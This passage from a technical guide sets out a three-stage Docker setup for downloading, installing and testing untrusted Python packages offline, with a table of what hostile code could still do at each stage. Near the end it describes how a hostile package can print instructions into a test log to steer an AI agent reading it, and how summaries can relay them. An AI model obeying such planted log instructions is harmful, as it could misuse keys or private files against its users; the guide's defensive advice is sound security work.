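  -v /srv/req:/req:ro,Z -v /srv/wheels:/wheels:Z analysis \
  pip download --no-cache-dir --only-binary :all: \
  --require-hashes -r /req/requirements.txt -d /wheels
```

User 1500 has to own `/srv/wheels` and the output directories in the later stages. `--only-binary :all:` makes `pip` accept only ready-built packages, so `pip` doesn't run any of the packages' code at this point. Some packages aren't available in this form, and the analyst would have to build those in a separate container.

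`--require-hashes` makes `pip` reject any file that doesn't match the hash in the package list. This catches a package that someone replaced after the analyst made the list, but not one that was malicious from the start.

This container has no private data or keys, but on Docker's default network it can contact any server. On a cloud machine, it may also be able to request the machine's credentials from an internal address. An egress proxy would prevent both if it permitted only `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`, the hosts from which `pip` normally downloads packages.

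The second container installs the packages offline:

```
docker run $SAFE --network none \
  -v /srv/wheels:/wheels:ro,Z -v /srv/deps:/deps:Z analysis \
  sh -c 'pip install --no-cache-dir --no-index --no-deps \
  --target /deps /wheels/*.whl'
```

`--no-index` tells `pip` to use only the downloaded files. The third container runs the tests on invented data:

```
docker run $SAFE --network none \
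  -v /srv/deps:/deps:ro,Z -v /srv/sample:/srv/data:ro,Z \
  -v /srv/test-out:/srv/out:Z -e PYTHONPATH=/deps analysis \
  python3 -m unittest discover -s /app/tests
```

| Stage | Network | Files available | What hostile code could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Package index, through a proxy | Package list | Supply a malicious package |
| Installation | None | Packages | Little, because the packages' code doesn't normally run |
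| Tests | None | Packages (read-only), invented data | Fake the results, leave a harmful file in the output |

On an SELinux host, the analyst can add `--security-opt label=type:analysis_script.process` to the two offline commands. That type forbids internet sockets, so the download must run as ordinary `container_t`.

A test that needs an outside service will fail in the offline container. The analyst can often replace the service with a small imitation in the same container, where programs can still connect to each other. This is safer than turning on the network for the whole test run.

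The test log is also untrusted. If an AI agent reads it to decide what to do next, a hostile package can print instructions for the agent in the log. The agent should therefore read the log without access to keys or private files, and a person should approve any action that needs them. Having one agent summarize the log for another doesn't remove this risk entirely, because even a short summary can pass on a hidden instruction.

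If the tests pass and the output looks normal, the analyst can run the hardened command on the real data, with `/srv/deps` mounted read-only. The packages might behave differently in this run, because hostile code can detect invented data and stay inactive until it is given real data. The real run therefore needs the same restrictions as the tests, and the analyst has to check its charts just as carefully.
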